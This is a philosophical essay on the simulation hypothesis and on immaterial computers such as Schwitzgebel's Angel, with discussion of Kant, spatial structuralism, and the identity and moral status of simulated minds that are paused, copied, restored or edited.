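Godfrey-Smith thinks that anyone who seriously suspects they are in a simulation should also doubt their memory. If hidden agents control your world, they may have made up your past as well. He mentions the film *Dark City*, in which something like an alien experiment reconfigures people's memories every day or so. He says that if human beings have simulators, those simulators are as likely to be of this kind as any other.

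This doubt extends to the last few seconds. Someone who has just concluded that they are probably in a simulation relies on memory for the earlier steps of their reasoning, including any arithmetic, and on background knowledge for their guesses about what simulators want. Godfrey-Smith thinks that once people suspend belief in the world around them, they should also suspend belief in the past, which leaves them too little to reason from. He does not claim that the simulation hypothesis refutes itself.

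Chalmers answers that someone who accepts virtual realism can suspect they are in a simulation without doubting their memory or background knowledge, because most of what a sim remembers could really have happened, in a world made of bits. Godfrey-Smith agrees that such a person can keep trusting their memory, but asks what reason they have to do so if they believe that agents with unknown motives control it.

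Chalmers treats mind control as a separate problem from simulation. Descartes imagined a demon that could tamper with people's reasoning without needing a computer. A simulation can also run without anyone altering its inhabitants' minds. Chalmers admits that simulation makes mind control easier, because code may be easier to manipulate than brains.

He is right that the two can diverge, but a subject can't tell from this whether anyone has altered its memories. The risk depends partly on where those memories are stored. If the character's mind runs on the same computer as the castle, someone who can edit the tree may also be able to edit the character's memory of it. The robot's memories are stored in its own head, so if the link carries only sensory signals and motor commands, the world program can show the robot false things but can't rewrite its memories of the workshop.

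Chalmers thinks the probability that human beings are sims is "at least 25 percent or so", while Schwitzgebel puts it at 0.1 to 1 percent. Godfrey-Smith gives no single figure, but he thinks it is far less than 1 percent likely that anyone would create the huge numbers of humanlike sims that the statistical argument requires.

### Could either of them leave?

The robot can leave the castle by disconnecting. It then sees the workshop through its own cameras again, and perhaps the gray box that was running the castle.

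The character can't walk out of its world, because no direction in its space leads to the workshop. In his 2012 blog post, Schwitzgebel compared human beings to minds born into a matrix they cannot break out of, "even in imagination". He is more cautious about sims in the later paper, where he says their inability to perceive the base level might be only contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise.

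Engineers could let the character perceive the base level by giving it a physical body. If its mind is a separate module, they can disconnect the module from the castle and connect it to a robot's cameras and motors. If it has a virtual brain, they can leave the brain in place and replace the signals in its virtual nerves with signals from the robot. Either way, the workshop would become its spatial environment, and the gray box would be an empirical object that it could walk up to and touch. The base level is therefore hidden from the character much as the far side of the Moon was hidden from everyone before 1959, although the character needs somebody outside to reveal it.

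The character's mind would still run on the same computer as before. Leaving a virtual world changes the spatial environment of the robot or the character, but both remain computational. The character would also have the same problem with words as the robot. When it saw the apple trees behind the workshop and said "Those are trees", its word "trees" would still refer to digital trees, so at first the sentence would be strictly false.

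The character might learn about its situation without going anywhere. The robot could tell it about the workshop and support the story by having a technician turn the sky green at noon. The character would then have good evidence that someone outside the castle controls the sky, although this wouldn't show that they do so with a computer.

The robot can't be certain that it has left, either. A world program that can imitate a castle could also imitate a workshop, and it could send the robot the sensations of disconnecting and then the sight of a familiar bench. Even if the robot has really disconnected, the workshop might be part of another simulation that it has never left.

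## The computer underneath, and whether it must be a physical thing

If the workshop is another simulation, some computer runs it, and if that computer is simulated too, another computer runs that simulation. Presumably the series ends with a computer that nobody simulates. The robot's case is "wholly computational" only in the sense that programs run both the subject and its world, with no living tissue involved. A program can't run itself, so something else must do the computing, which for the castle is a gray box of metal and silicon.

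Schwitzgebel (2017), in *How to Build an Immaterial Computer*, requires only that the underlying computer be concrete (unlike the number seven), exist in time, and be able to change from one state to another. He doesn't think it has to consist of matter.

### When the power fails

Suppose the game character's mind and its castle run on the same computer. Unplugging the computer would end both, but if the character burns the castle down, the computer keeps running and computes the flames. Schwitzgebel calls this the *asymmetric dependence* of the simulated level on the base level.

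He allows for exceptions in which someone has arranged for an act inside the simulation to destroy the base level. For example, an engineer could wire a lever in the castle to the box's power switch. The character would then have power over the box, but the box could still exist without the castle and run a payroll program instead.

Schwitzgebel mentions several philosophical accounts of this kind of dependence without choosing one. If the castle *supervenes* on the computer, nothing in the castle can differ unless something in the computer differs too. The computer can still change without the castle changing, as when a technician swaps a memory chip for another with the same contents. But supervenience is only a claim about which differences go together, and it doesn't explain why they do.

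The other accounts try to explain it. If events in the computer *constitute* events in the castle, the castle's events are made up of the computer's, as a wave is made up of moving water. Schwitzgebel suggests that the treasure chest may be "nothing but" computational processes, whereas calling those processes nothing but the chest would be less accurate. *Grounding* is a looser relation. One fact grounds another if the second holds because of the first, but not as a later effect of it. For example, a party is going on because people are dancing and drinking in the kitchen, but the dancing doesn't cause the party a moment later.

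The power cut involves both kinds of "because". Pulling the plug causes the processor to stop a moment later. The castle ends at the moment the processing stops, rather than as a later effect of it.

This is harder to say about the character's experience. A functionalist who thinks experience is nothing more than the right organization can treat the experience like the castle. On Chalmers's view, only a law of nature ties experience to organization, so the computer doesn't constitute the experience. The power cut ends the character's experience on either view, but "nothing but computational processes" is a much safer description of the chest than of the character.

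### Turing's machine

To find out what a computer has to be made of, it helps to start with a very simple one. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a strip of tape. The tape is unlimited in at least one direction and has room for one symbol at each position. A *Turing machine* has:

- a finite set of states, including one to start in and at least one in which it halts;
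- a finite set of symbols, including a blank;
- a head that reads the symbol at its current position, can replace it, and can move one position left or right;
- a *transition function*, which is a finite table of rules.

Each rule has the form δ(state, symbol) = (new state, new symbol, direction). A machine that adds one stroke to a row of strokes needs only two rules. In the state SCAN, if it reads a stroke, it leaves the stroke, stays in SCAN and moves right. If it reads a blank, it writes a stroke, moves right and halts. Starting at the left end of three strokes, it passes over all three, adds a fourth and stops.

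A Turing machine is slow, but given enough time and tape, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve with an algorithm, including working out what happens next in a virtual world. Its tape can hold the joint state (w, m) of the world and the minds in it, and its rules can repeatedly compute the next joint state.

The definition does not refer to paper or metal. Schwitzgebel quotes Putnam's remark from the 1960s that computation does not have to take place in a material substance. A machine could in theory run on ectoplasm.

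### Ten minutes in a meadow

Kate and Peer are two characters in Egan's *Permutation City*. Schwitzgebel imagines them as conscious artificial minds lying on soft, dry grass in mild sunshine and watching the clouds. To them, this lasts about ten minutes.

Outside, those ten minutes could take almost any length of time. A 22nd-century computer might produce them in a split second. A computer of the early 21st century might need days, months or years, depending on how much computing power human-like experience takes. *The Weirdness of the World* estimates a few hours or months. ENIAC, a room-sized machine from the 1940s, would need vastly longer, and a crew would have to maintain it perfectly for many generations. Kate and Peer couldn't tell which machine was running them, because the clouds would slow down exactly as much as their thoughts.

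The last machine in the series is a single head moving along a very long strip of paper, erasing and writing 1s and 0s. Schwitzgebel admits that someone standing beside the strip would find it hard to believe that two minds and a meadow depended on it. This gives him some qualms about the assumptions that led to that conclusion. But he has argued elsewhere that every general theory of consciousness has bizarre consequences, so he doesn't treat bizarreness as a refutation.

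The step to paper tape relies on more than Turing's result, because two machines can solve the same problems in very different ways. A lookup table, for example, can reproduce another machine's outputs without its inner workings. If those workings matter for consciousness, a tape that only delivered the right final answers might not be enough for Kate to exist. Schwitzgebel's argument can avoid this problem because a tape can also hold a separate record for every neuron in Kate's simulated brain and update each record from the others, so that altering one changes what Kate does later.

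According to Schwitzgebel, the more orthodox view among people who accept that AI could be conscious is that it could be made of any material that can carry out the right computation. He also describes some coherent ways to disagree, which lead critics to different conclusions about which machines could be conscious.

Someone who thinks a slow enough computer couldn't be conscious will stop at ENIAC, or perhaps at the early 21st-century machine. They can't appeal to anything Kate would notice, so they need some other reason why speed should matter. Someone who thinks experience requires many parallel processes whose results are later combined will stop at the tape, because its single head does one thing at a time. Someone who thinks the material matters may stop anywhere. Schwitzgebel's example is a critic who accepts integrated circuits and lasers but not transistors and tape. A critic who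 insists on living tissue will reject even the 22nd-century machine. A supporter of integrated information theory might accept that machine if it were wired the right way, but would reject the ordinary computer.

### Building Angel

Schwitzgebel's next computer is a soul of the kind René Descartes believed in. It can think and have experiences, it exists in time and it has causal powers, but it has no size, shape or position. It also has a perfect memory. Schwitzgebel calls it Angel. Each part of a Turing machine has a counterpart in Angel's mental life:

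| Turing machine | Angel |
|---|---|
| State | A mood, on a scale from extreme sadness, where he starts, to extreme happiness, where he halts |
| Symbol | An imagined musical pitch, with middle C as the blank |
| Tape | Remembered pairings of whole numbers with pitches |
| Position of the head | A running total that he keeps in mind |
| Reading | Recalling the pitch that goes with the running total |
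| Writing | Memorizing a new pitch for that number |
| Moving right or left | Adding one or subtracting one |

Angel only has to memorize a finite number of pairings to have an endless tape, because every other number counts as middle C.

In Schwitzgebel's sample, the numbers from 0 to 8 go with the pitches E, D sharp, E, D sharp, E, B, D, C and A. (These are the opening notes of Beethoven's *Für Elise*.) Suppose that Angel is 23 percent happy and his running total is +2. He recalls the pitch for +2, which is E5, the second E above middle C. One of his rules covers this combination:

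δ(23% happy, E5) = (52% happy, G4, add one)

So he memorizes G4 as the new pitch for +2, becomes 52 percent happy and adds one to his total.

| | Mood | Running total | Pitch for +2 | Pitch for +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23% happy | +2 | E5 | D♯5 |
| After | 52% happy | +3 | G4 | D♯5 |

He now recalls D♯5 and follows whichever rule applies to that pitch when he is 52 percent happy. If his total ever returns to +2, he will recall G4 instead of E5.

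That is all Angel does, but if standard computational theory is right, he can carry out any computation that a material computer can, so he could run the program for Kate and Peer's meadow. He halts only in his state of most extreme happiness, so he would reach that state only when the program stops and their world ends.

Some critics may find Angel easier to accept than the tape, even though he comes at the end of the series and so seems the hardest case for all of them. Schwitzgebel could suppose that Angel thinks extremely fast, which would satisfy the critic who cares about speed, and that Angel keeps many running totals at once, which might satisfy the one who cares about parallel processing. Only critics who think the material matters have to reject Angel regardless of his other features.

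One reader of the 2017 post argued that a pitch requires something that vibrates, and that without it Angel has only a number. Another pointed out that we hear sounds as coming from some direction and distance, so imagining a sound may involve imagining space. Schwitzgebel answered that on the Cartesian view a soul could imagine a pitch, or even vibrating air, without anything material doing the imagining. Imagining a space does not put the imaginer in it, just as dreaming of Paris does not put the dreamer in France. If moods and sounds still seem too bodily (Descartes thought they normally arise from the soul's union with a body), Angel could use purely mathematical thoughts.

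A third reader complained that a Cartesian soul is a "magic mind", because we can't explain how it recalls or adds and can only say that it does. The reader suggested simply imagining an immaterial Turing machine that works by magic. That would also suit Schwitzgebel's argument. He chose a soul because it is the most familiar example of something immaterial, and he says in the later book that the thing underneath needn't be mental. It only needs to have enough structure to compute and to be something materialism doesn't allow.

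### Knocking on Kant's door

If the meadow can run on any computer, and Angel is a computer, it is conceivable that Angel runs the meadow. Kate would see Peer lying a meter to her left and clouds far above them both, even though nothing in Angel would be to the left of or above anything else.

Schwitzgebel uses this to explain Kant's transcendental idealism, which he reduces to two claims. The first is that space depends on our minds, so things in themselves have no spatial properties. The second is that neither science nor pure reflection can tell us what things are fundamentally like in themselves. Kant scholars disagree about what Kant meant, and Schwitzgebel offers his reading as a defensible one. If it isn't Kant's view, he is happy to attribute it to a hypothetical philosopher called Kant*.

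On this reading, space isn't an illusion, and Kate is right that Peer is a meter away. The meadow has spatial properties because something with a structure of its own reliably gives her such experiences. Schwitzgebel compares space with taste, although Kant called such comparisons inadequate in the *Critique* (he used a similar one elsewhere). Tastes can be arranged by how sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savory they are, so each food has a location among possible tastes. Aliens who couldn't taste would be missing only how the food affects us. Similarly, space might be the way our minds keep track of one another and of other parts of Angel.

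The comparison fails in two ways. Many things, such as photons, have no taste, while Kant thinks we perceive every external thing as being in space. We can also investigate what underlies sweetness by studying sugar and nerves. According to Kant, we can't do the same for space, because any experiment concerns objects that already appear to us in space.

Angel illustrates Kant's first claim much better than the second, because a base level can be outside space without being unknowable. An engineer can show the game character the gray box by giving the character a body in the workshop. No one could show Angel to Kate this way, since there is nowhere for her new body to stand, but he might still tell her about himself. He could make the clouds spell out the table of rules by writing on his own memories. Kate would have to take his word for much of this, and he might be lying, but if he told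 the truth she could at least form a correct idea of what lay beneath the meadow. Schwitzgebel says only that Angel's fundamental structure might be unknowable to the people he runs. To reach the second claim, Schwitzgebel has to add that Angel stays silent, or that the thing underneath is too strange for them to understand.

Time is harder to remove than space. Kant thought that time, too, belongs to the way we perceive things. But a computer has to pass from one state to the next, which seems to require change and therefore time. If Angel were outside time, he could not first be 23 percent happy and then 52 percent happy. Some philosophers have argued that computation can be purely abstract, with no events occurring one after another. Schwitzgebel finds this difficult to assess and doesn't rely on it. Partly for this reason, he says his scenario only "knocks on Kant's door".

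The later book notes that relativity joins space and time so closely that it may be difficult to make only one of them depend on our minds. If effects can't come before their causes, causation may have to depend on our minds too. A complete transcendental idealist would then have to replace Angel, who exists in time and has causal powers, with something we could describe only by listing what it isn't. The book compares the version with Angel to a game ("paint-ball Kant for a prepaid hour") and the complete version to a home invasion.

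Chalmers suggested that the view might be closer to that of F. W. J. Schelling, a later German idealist, than to Kant's. Schwitzgebel replies in a note to the book that this could be right if the base level had to be a mind. But his view requires only that the base level be nonmaterial, and he uses a mind as an example.

Whether materialism would be false in the meadow depends on how we define it. Schwitzgebel's materialist believes that physical science can discover the fundamental nature of things. Kate's physicists would discover virtual grass and virtual atoms but never Angel's moods, so materialism would be false by this definition. A reader of the 2019 post preferred to say that the physical world would be real but *emerge* from something deeper. Schwitzgebel replied that cases like this call the usual categories into question.

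Physicists have their own reasons for considering a base level without space. Chalmers mentions string theory and other attempts to combine quantum mechanics with relativity, in which space may arise from something non-spatial. If one of these theories is right, the most fundamental things are outside space, but few people would conclude that they are souls. Being outside space is therefore different from being non-physical, and someone who finds Angel ridiculous could still accept that the computer underneath us, if there is one, is a physical thing with no location.

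### Is Angel in space after all?

Schwitzgebel himself raises a serious objection to the first of Kant's claims. Distances in Kate's world are extremely reliable. They fit with how long it takes to walk somewhere, which nail a magnet pulls harder and where a stone will land. Something in Angel must account for this, so his memories must somehow model relations such as "next to" and "across the river from". A *structuralist* about space holds that being spatial is just having such a pattern of relations, or whatever underlies it. If so, Angel has spatial properties, and Kate's experiences track them.

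Chalmers's spatial functionalism, on which space is whatever plays the role of space, provides an argument of this kind. It was designed for physics, but we can apply it to the meadow:

1. Space is whatever plays the space role.
2. Given the facts about Angel's moods, memories and rules, certain relations among his memories play that role for the meadow.
3. Kate and Peer, or the memories that underlie them, stand in those relations.
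4. So Kate and Peer are in space.

Even Angel's tape has something like a space. His running total can't get from +2 to +4 without passing through +3, and he can change only the pitch at the current number. So the whole numbers serve partly as places, just as the three cells of the toy corridor did. But this line of numbers isn't the space Kate sees, because the records for two blades of grass that touch might be a million numbers apart.

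Schwitzgebel first replies that some versions of structuralism are compatible with transcendental idealism. If our experiences of space are part of the pattern that makes something spatial, just as tasting sweet to us is part of what makes something sweet, then nothing is spatial independently of minds. He adds that the connection has to be strict. Using our experiences to find spatial relations isn't enough if those relations could have been spatial without anyone experiencing them.

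Chalmers's own view, on which a role identifies the spatial property, allows that. He defends spatial functionalism against Schwitzgebel in *The Virtual as the Digital*. Other accounts don't mention experience at all. Dees (2021), in *Spacetime Functionalism*, explores the view that the structure of space and time is grounded in the role that regions play in the laws of nature. On this view, a meadow with nobody in it would be spatial as long as its laws worked in the right way.

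The first reply also makes Angel less important than he seemed. If being spatial consists partly in giving us certain experiences, then things aren't spatial in themselves even if there is no simulation and the universe consists of ordinary matter. Someone who holds this theory of space can therefore become a transcendental idealist without supposing an immaterial computer, and supposing one won't persuade anyone who rejects the theory. Angel can still help people imagine the conclusion.

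The second reply is for structuralists who leave experience out. The objection assumes that Kate lives in a large, stable world whose objects relate to one another in the expected ways whether or not she is looking. Schwitzgebel could change Angel so that this is false. As in the toy and random simulations, the meadow might be tiny or about to end. Angel could leave out most of the meadow's details until somebody's thoughts required them, or add them afterwards and edit people's memories to match. If hardly anything exists beyond Kate's experiences, there may be too little for a structuralist to call space.

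This reply makes Kate wrong about much of what she believes, and Schwitzgebel admits that it comes close to skepticism. It also conflicts with his definition of a virtual reality, which requires the world to respond to what its subjects do. If Kate reaches for Peer's hand and feels it where she expected to, something in Angel must have worked out where the hand was. The more reliably this happens, the more structure Angel needs, and the stronger the structuralist's case becomes. So the reply works best for a world that is brief or badly made. In a note to the later book, Schwitzgebel concedes that Angel might have spatial properties on certain versions of structuralism.

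But structuralists don't have to locate Angel himself anywhere. In the castle, the chest is two meters from the robot's empirical body, but that doesn't put the gray box in the castle. Likewise, if relations among Angel's memories amount to a distance of one meter between Kate and Peer, it doesn't follow that Angel is a meter from anything. He would contain a space without being located in one. This view counts against the claim that space depends on minds, because the distances would exist in Angel whether or not Kate perceived them. It doesn't undermine the more modest claim that a spatial world could run on a computer that isn't located in any wider space.

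### From conceivable to possible

Schwitzgebel says that if Kate and Peer are conceivable, it is also conceivable that a nonmaterial computer implements them. This doesn't follow just from Kate, Peer and Angel each being conceivable. We can conceive that the only number in a sealed envelope is even, or that it is odd, but not that it is both. To combine Angel with the meadow, Schwitzgebel needs the premise that it doesn't matter what a computer is made of. A reader who accepts silicon minds only because silicon is physical and can have the right electrical dynamics has no reason to grant this premise.

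Even if the combination is conceivable, it may be impossible in the way that water without hydrogen is. If experience is a kind of physical process, no soul could produce Kate's experience by humming. Schwitzgebel is impatient with materialists who can't conceive of Angel. He says that if someone thinks materialism excludes nothing we can coherently conceive, either their materialism "lacks teeth" or they set an unusually high bar for conceivability.

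His argument therefore needs the weaker reading of "might be true", which requires only that nobody can rule the scenario out. He thinks we could rule it out only by assuming from the start that it is false, as the philosopher G. E. Moore did with skepticism about the external world. Artificial minds in a virtual reality might have evidence very similar to ours, even if we have excellent evidence that everything is material, or even that only creatures with biological brains are conscious. For example, neuroscientists in Kate's world would open virtual heads and find virtual brains.

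This reply is effective against people who already accept that a program could be conscious. Someone who believes on general grounds that consciousness requires life will say there are no such neuroscientists, and will cite human evidence about brains as part of the reason. They may be wrong, but the story about Kate can't show that, because it assumes she is conscious.

None of this makes Angel likely, and Schwitzgebel is about 55 percent confident in materialism. But he thinks transcendental idealism in general deserves to be taken seriously, for four reasons. Materialists have trouble defining "material" and explaining consciousness. If we might be in a simulation, he sees no reason to assume that its base level is spatial. Our cosmology has often changed and may cover only a tiny part of what exists. We also know external things mostly through their effects on our senses, and things with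 very different natures might affect our senses in the same way.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Arguments that we are in a simulation usually begin with the computers people know about, all of which are material, and predict that someone will build better ones. Schwitzgebel could answer that if we are in a simulation, these computers belong to the simulated level and so aren't evidence about what the base level is like. But without them we would have much less reason to suspect that we are in a simulation.

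### Can a soul have the right causal organization?

Chalmers, like Kanai and Ma, holds that a machine running a program must have real parts that affect one another in the way the program specifies.

Angel does better on this test than a rock. If something changed his memory for +2 from E5 to A4 just before he recalled it, he would follow a different rule, and his later moods and memories could be different. Nobody needs a codebook to find these states in him. In the comments on the 2017 post, Schwitzgebel accepts that there is "durable structure and probably causation in Angel".

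This commits him to a more complicated soul than Descartes believed in, since Descartes thought the mind had no parts. For Angel to have separate components, his memory for +2 has to be able to change while his memory for +3 stays the same. The components don't have to be in different places, but his having them has to be a fact about Angel, not just about how we describe him.

Free will causes a further problem, because whether a machine implements a computation also depends on what it would do in other situations. If Angel is free to get bored and hum the wrong note, he might follow every rule today and still not meet this condition. Schwitzgebel acknowledges in a note that such freedom would complicate the example, since the description of the computation might have to include Angel's power to do otherwise. The simplest solution is to suppose Angel can't disobey.

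Angel's own consciousness raises another problem. He experiences moods and pitches and may know nothing about meadows, while Kate experiences sunshine without knowing about the pitches. Some theories imply that one conscious being can't be part of another, as integrated information theory does through its exclusion postulate. On these theories, Angel or Kate could be conscious, but not both. An unconscious immaterial computer would avoid this problem, though it is harder to picture.

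So someone who cares about causal organization can accept Angel if they think causes don't have to be physical. Someone who thinks causes must be physical has to reject him, but can still accept Kate and Peer on a 22nd-century computer.

The robot would have trouble using Angel. A cable can connect its computer brain to the gray box because both are in the workshop, but Angel has nowhere to plug in a cable. If he could change the voltages in the robot's head anyway, we would again face Princess Elisabeth's question of how an immaterial mind can move a material body. Schwitzgebel avoids this by having Angel run everything, so that he never has to act on anything material. Angel would therefore have to run the robot's computer brain and the workshop as well as the castle. The robot would still remember picking up the cable and connecting itself, but both the cable and the metal head it plugged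 into would consist of remembered notes.

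## What the operator can do to such a subject, and what it is owed

The *operator*, meaning whoever controls the computer, can do things to a computational subject that nobody can do to a human being, because a computer can stop between two steps, keep its state in storage and continue whenever somebody restarts it. A surgeon can't stop a patient's brain completely and then restart it a week later as if nothing had happened.

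What these operations do to the subject depends partly on what makes it the same individual over time. On the *psychological view*, a subject continues as long as its memories, character and intentions carry over from moment to moment. On the *physical view*, it is tied to the physical thing that does its thinking, which for the game character in the castle would be a particular computer. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we shouldn't care so much about identity. He thought you have what matters in survival if some future person has the right psychological connections to you, even if that person is strictly someone else.

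### Pausing and slowing

Let (w, m) again be the joint state of the castle and the mind in it. The computer calculates each pair from the previous one. If the operator pauses the computer after one pair and restarts it a year later, the next pair is exactly what it would have been without the pause, so the character could not detect the missing year from its memory or surroundings. Schwitzgebel suggests that if human beings have simulators, those simulators may be able to pause us without our realizing it.

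To hide a pause from a character, the operator has to stop its mind and the virtual castle at the same time. Otherwise the character will see a candle suddenly shrink by an inch, if only its mind stopped, or see the flame freeze, if only the castle did. Visitors with headsets aren't paused, so they may mention how much time has passed. For a robot connected to the castle, the operator would also have to stop the computer in its head, and the robot would still find out when it disconnected and saw a calendar.

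The subject survives a pause on both views of identity, since the same computer resumes with the same memories. It is less clear whether the subject exists during the pause. Unlike a sleeping brain, which stays active, a paused computer only holds a pattern. Perhaps the best comparison is a chess game adjourned overnight. The same game resumes in the morning, and it seems to matter little whether it existed in between.

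A pause is dangerous because nothing guarantees that it will end. An operator who means to resume on Monday may lose interest, and the pause can become a death without any particular moment when the change happens. The character feels nothing while paused, but it may lose everything it would have gone on to do.

Slowing a computer amounts to adding many tiny pauses, so the character can't notice that either. But the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as unresolved whether the duration of a good or bad experience should count in objective or subjective time. If the character has a ten-minute headache, the program might run so slowly that those ten minutes take ten years in the workshop. Measured in objective time, the headache would be terrible, and the operator could make it trivial by buying a faster processor, without changing anything the character feels,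 so subjective time seems the better measure. Slowness can still harm the character's interests, however. If people in the workshop vote on whether to delete the castle, they will finish before the character can argue against it.

### Copying and moving

To copy the character, the operator stops the program, puts (w, m) on a second computer and runs the program on both. If it then rains in only one of the castles, the two characters will soon have different thoughts, and nearly everyone would agree there are two subjects.

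They would disagree about which of the two went to bed in the castle the night before. On the physical view, it was the one on the old computer. The psychological view gives no reason to pick either, since both remember the evening equally well and one individual can't be identical to two. Some of its defenders conclude that the original ceased to exist when it divided. Parfit would tell the character not to worry, because both successors preserve what matters in survival.

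If the operator erases the old computer after making the copy, the psychological view implies that the character has moved, while the physical view implies that it has died and left a replica. But computers constantly move data within memory, and data centers move running programs between machines. Someone who holds the physical view has to say that the character dies each time, or explain why moving between computers kills it when moving within one computer's memory doesn't. One possible explanation is that the subject survives gradual change but not sudden change, since human bodies also replace their matter gradually. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, draws a corresponding distinction between replacing a brain gradually and uploading it from a scan.

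### One experience or two?

Suppose the weather is the same in both castles. The two computers start from the same state, run the same program and receive no input from outside, so their states always match. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers a combined mind-and-virtual-reality program running on two computers in this way. He compares two views: *Duplication*, on which there are two streams of experience that feel exactly alike, and *Unification*, on which there is one stream with two physical bases. Bostrom sets personal identity aside, because one person might have two such experiences at once, or two people might share one.

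Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so nobody could object to the copying for that reason. The same would hold for torturing someone if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. He adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case random processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any new pain or pleasure.

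His other main argument is that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will be misled into reading 3.1. We can still rely on our own reading, because if the true temperature is 2.7, far more observers see 2.7 than 3.1. But under Unification, each exact experience counts only once, however many brains have it. There would then be as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so we could not infer the true temperature from our own reading.

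Under unification, whether a brain produces experience also depends on remote events. In Bostrom's example, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it happens to enter a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature was Arnold Zuboff's, which favored Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with identical sensory input. Surgeons swap them piece by piece until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you end up on the other side of the table without ever seeming to cross it. Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about identity, and that each lump of brain matter can have its own experience at every stage, whichever one we call yours.

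The ethical argument for Duplication has a gap. If two people could share one experience, a torturer who copies the victim might wrong a second person without adding to the pain. A supporter of Unification could therefore still condemn the copying. Bostrom says that the objection disappears "at least on hedonistic grounds", which leaves room for this reply. The argument from evidence doesn't have this gap and seems stronger.

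### Redundant hardware

Bostrom imagines splitting a computer lengthwise to find out when a second experience begins. He starts with a copper wire and imagines a plane along its axis, which no current happens to cross. He then slides a sheet of insulation into the plane and pulls the two halves apart. Doing the same to every wire, logic gate and memory register turns one computer into two. An imaginary plane can't create a mind, and moving apart two halves that already work independently shouldn't create one either, so Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Until then, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half, but with the insulation in place each half would respond to its own inputs.

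No current crossed the plane anyway, so the insulation changes only what would have happened in other circumstances. This is a problem for the view that experience depends entirely on how a computer's parts actually affect one another, and that counterfactuals are useful only as evidence of those effects. On that view, the unsplit computer already seems to contain two flows of current, or two thousand if we imagine thinner slices, and there is some reason to count each as a mind. Bostrom's answer is easier to believe, at least about the number of minds.

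His test has consequences for computers with backup hardware. Suppose the designers double every gate in the character's computer and join the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair. If one gate fails, its partner still supplies the output. There is only one stream of experience, because neither circuit works alone for longer than a single operation, which is far too simple to produce experience. Now suppose the circuits run separately for two gates before joining, then for a thousand, then for a large part of the circuit over a long time. Once a separate stretch is extensive enough to produce an experience by itself, that fragment of experience occurs twice. If the circuits never rejoin, the whole stream occurs twice.

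The number of streams of experience therefore depends on what redundant processors do with their results. Three processors that vote after every small step, and all continue from the winning answer, would give the character one stream. If each processor kept its own results and only sounded an alarm when they differed, there would be three streams, although the castle would look the same from inside. An operator who chose the second arrangement to protect the character from errors would triple the amount of pain whenever it had a toothache.

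Bostrom also considers unreliable gates, such as one that gives the right output 99 percent of the time. With luck, a computer made of such gates could go through all the right steps. If the gates were completely random, the same sequence of steps would be a coincidence, and the computer wouldn't be running the program. He finds it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact degree of unreliability in between. He suggests that its quantity declines gradually, so that a system might produce 0.85 of a mind. Any pain would feel just as bad to that mind, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

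Bostrom thinks this could also happen to Joe, the man whose neurons surgeons replace with chips. The quantity of Joe's experience might shrink while its quality stayed the same, and then Joe would not be mistaken about what he feels. If so, Chalmers's fading argument fails. Bostrom also mentions an alternative, that it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer runs the program. That is easier to understand than 0.85 of a mind, but an operator deciding how much such a computer's pain matters would still want something like a number.

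### Restoring, editing and deleting

A save point is a stored copy of (w, m). If the operator saves the castle at noon and restores it at five, the character returns to its noon state with no memory of the afternoon. On the physical view, the same character has lost its memory of five hours, as a person might after heavy drinking. On the psychological view, restoring is like copying, except that the copies live one after the other. The first lives from noon until five, when it ends and the second starts from the same noon state. That may be no great loss when the copies differ by only five hours. But if the save point is twenty years old, hardly anything of the adult character survives, and restoring it looks much more like killing.

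Schwitzgebel says that simulators who rewind a world, adjust a few things and restart it would "in a sense" change the past. But they would not undo what anyone had felt. If a character broke its arm and the simulators then rewound the world to before the injury, the pain still occurred, even though the restored world contains no trace of it.

The operator could also restore the castle and change nothing. One participant in the forum discussion *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* argues that a brain that is reset and given the same input should have the very same experience again. The character would then suffer a second time if Duplication is true. Under Unification, which applies across time as well as space, the operator could replay the afternoon a thousand times without adding any pain.

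A ruler could use save points to stay in power. A post on the blog Cold Takes imagines a virtual community whose software resets the surroundings and the people if certain things change, such as who governs or which religion is dominant. The author finds this disturbing because it could make authoritarian rule last for a very long time, though the same method might permanently protect particular human rights. Rebels could never learn from a failed attempt because they would forget it after the reset, but a connected robot would remember it and could help them.

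An operator can also make more selective edits. Turning the castle's sky green changes w, and the character can still wonder why it happened. Erasing the character's memory of the green sky changes m. The subject survives any edit of this kind on the physical view, but on the psychological view it survives only small edits, and a large enough one replaces it with a different subject. At the extreme, the operator would control every choice as well as every memory, as in Dainton's passive simulations. Chalmers compares this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies its user with experiences.

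The operator can also change f, the rule by which the mind responds to what it perceives, so that the character no longer minds being hungry or no longer wants to leave. If a visitor then asked, the character would sincerely say it was content. That answer would be poor evidence that the operator treats it well, because the operator's change produced the answer.

If a save point remains, deleting the character only pauses its life. Deleting the last copy ends its life on either view of identity. It is harder to judge the deletion of one of two copies that are still running identically. Unification implies that no experience stops. Given Duplication, one stream of experience stops, but all of the character's memories, plans and friendships continue on the other computer. Someone who agrees with Parfit could therefore accept Duplication and still think this much less bad than an ordinary death.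 This reasoning no longer applies once the copies have lived apart for a year, since each then has plans and friends of its own.

### Why the material shouldn't matter morally

If the character is conscious, deleting it seems morally different from deleting a spreadsheet. The pain of a stubbed toe is bad because of how it feels, and you can know it is bad without knowing what nerve cells are made of. If Joe still feels pain after his surgery, kicking him is as wrong as it was before. So what a subject is made of could matter morally only if it affected what the subject feels, or something else in its life that we care about, such as its plans. A biological naturalist like Seth could accept all of this and still doubt that the character feels anything.

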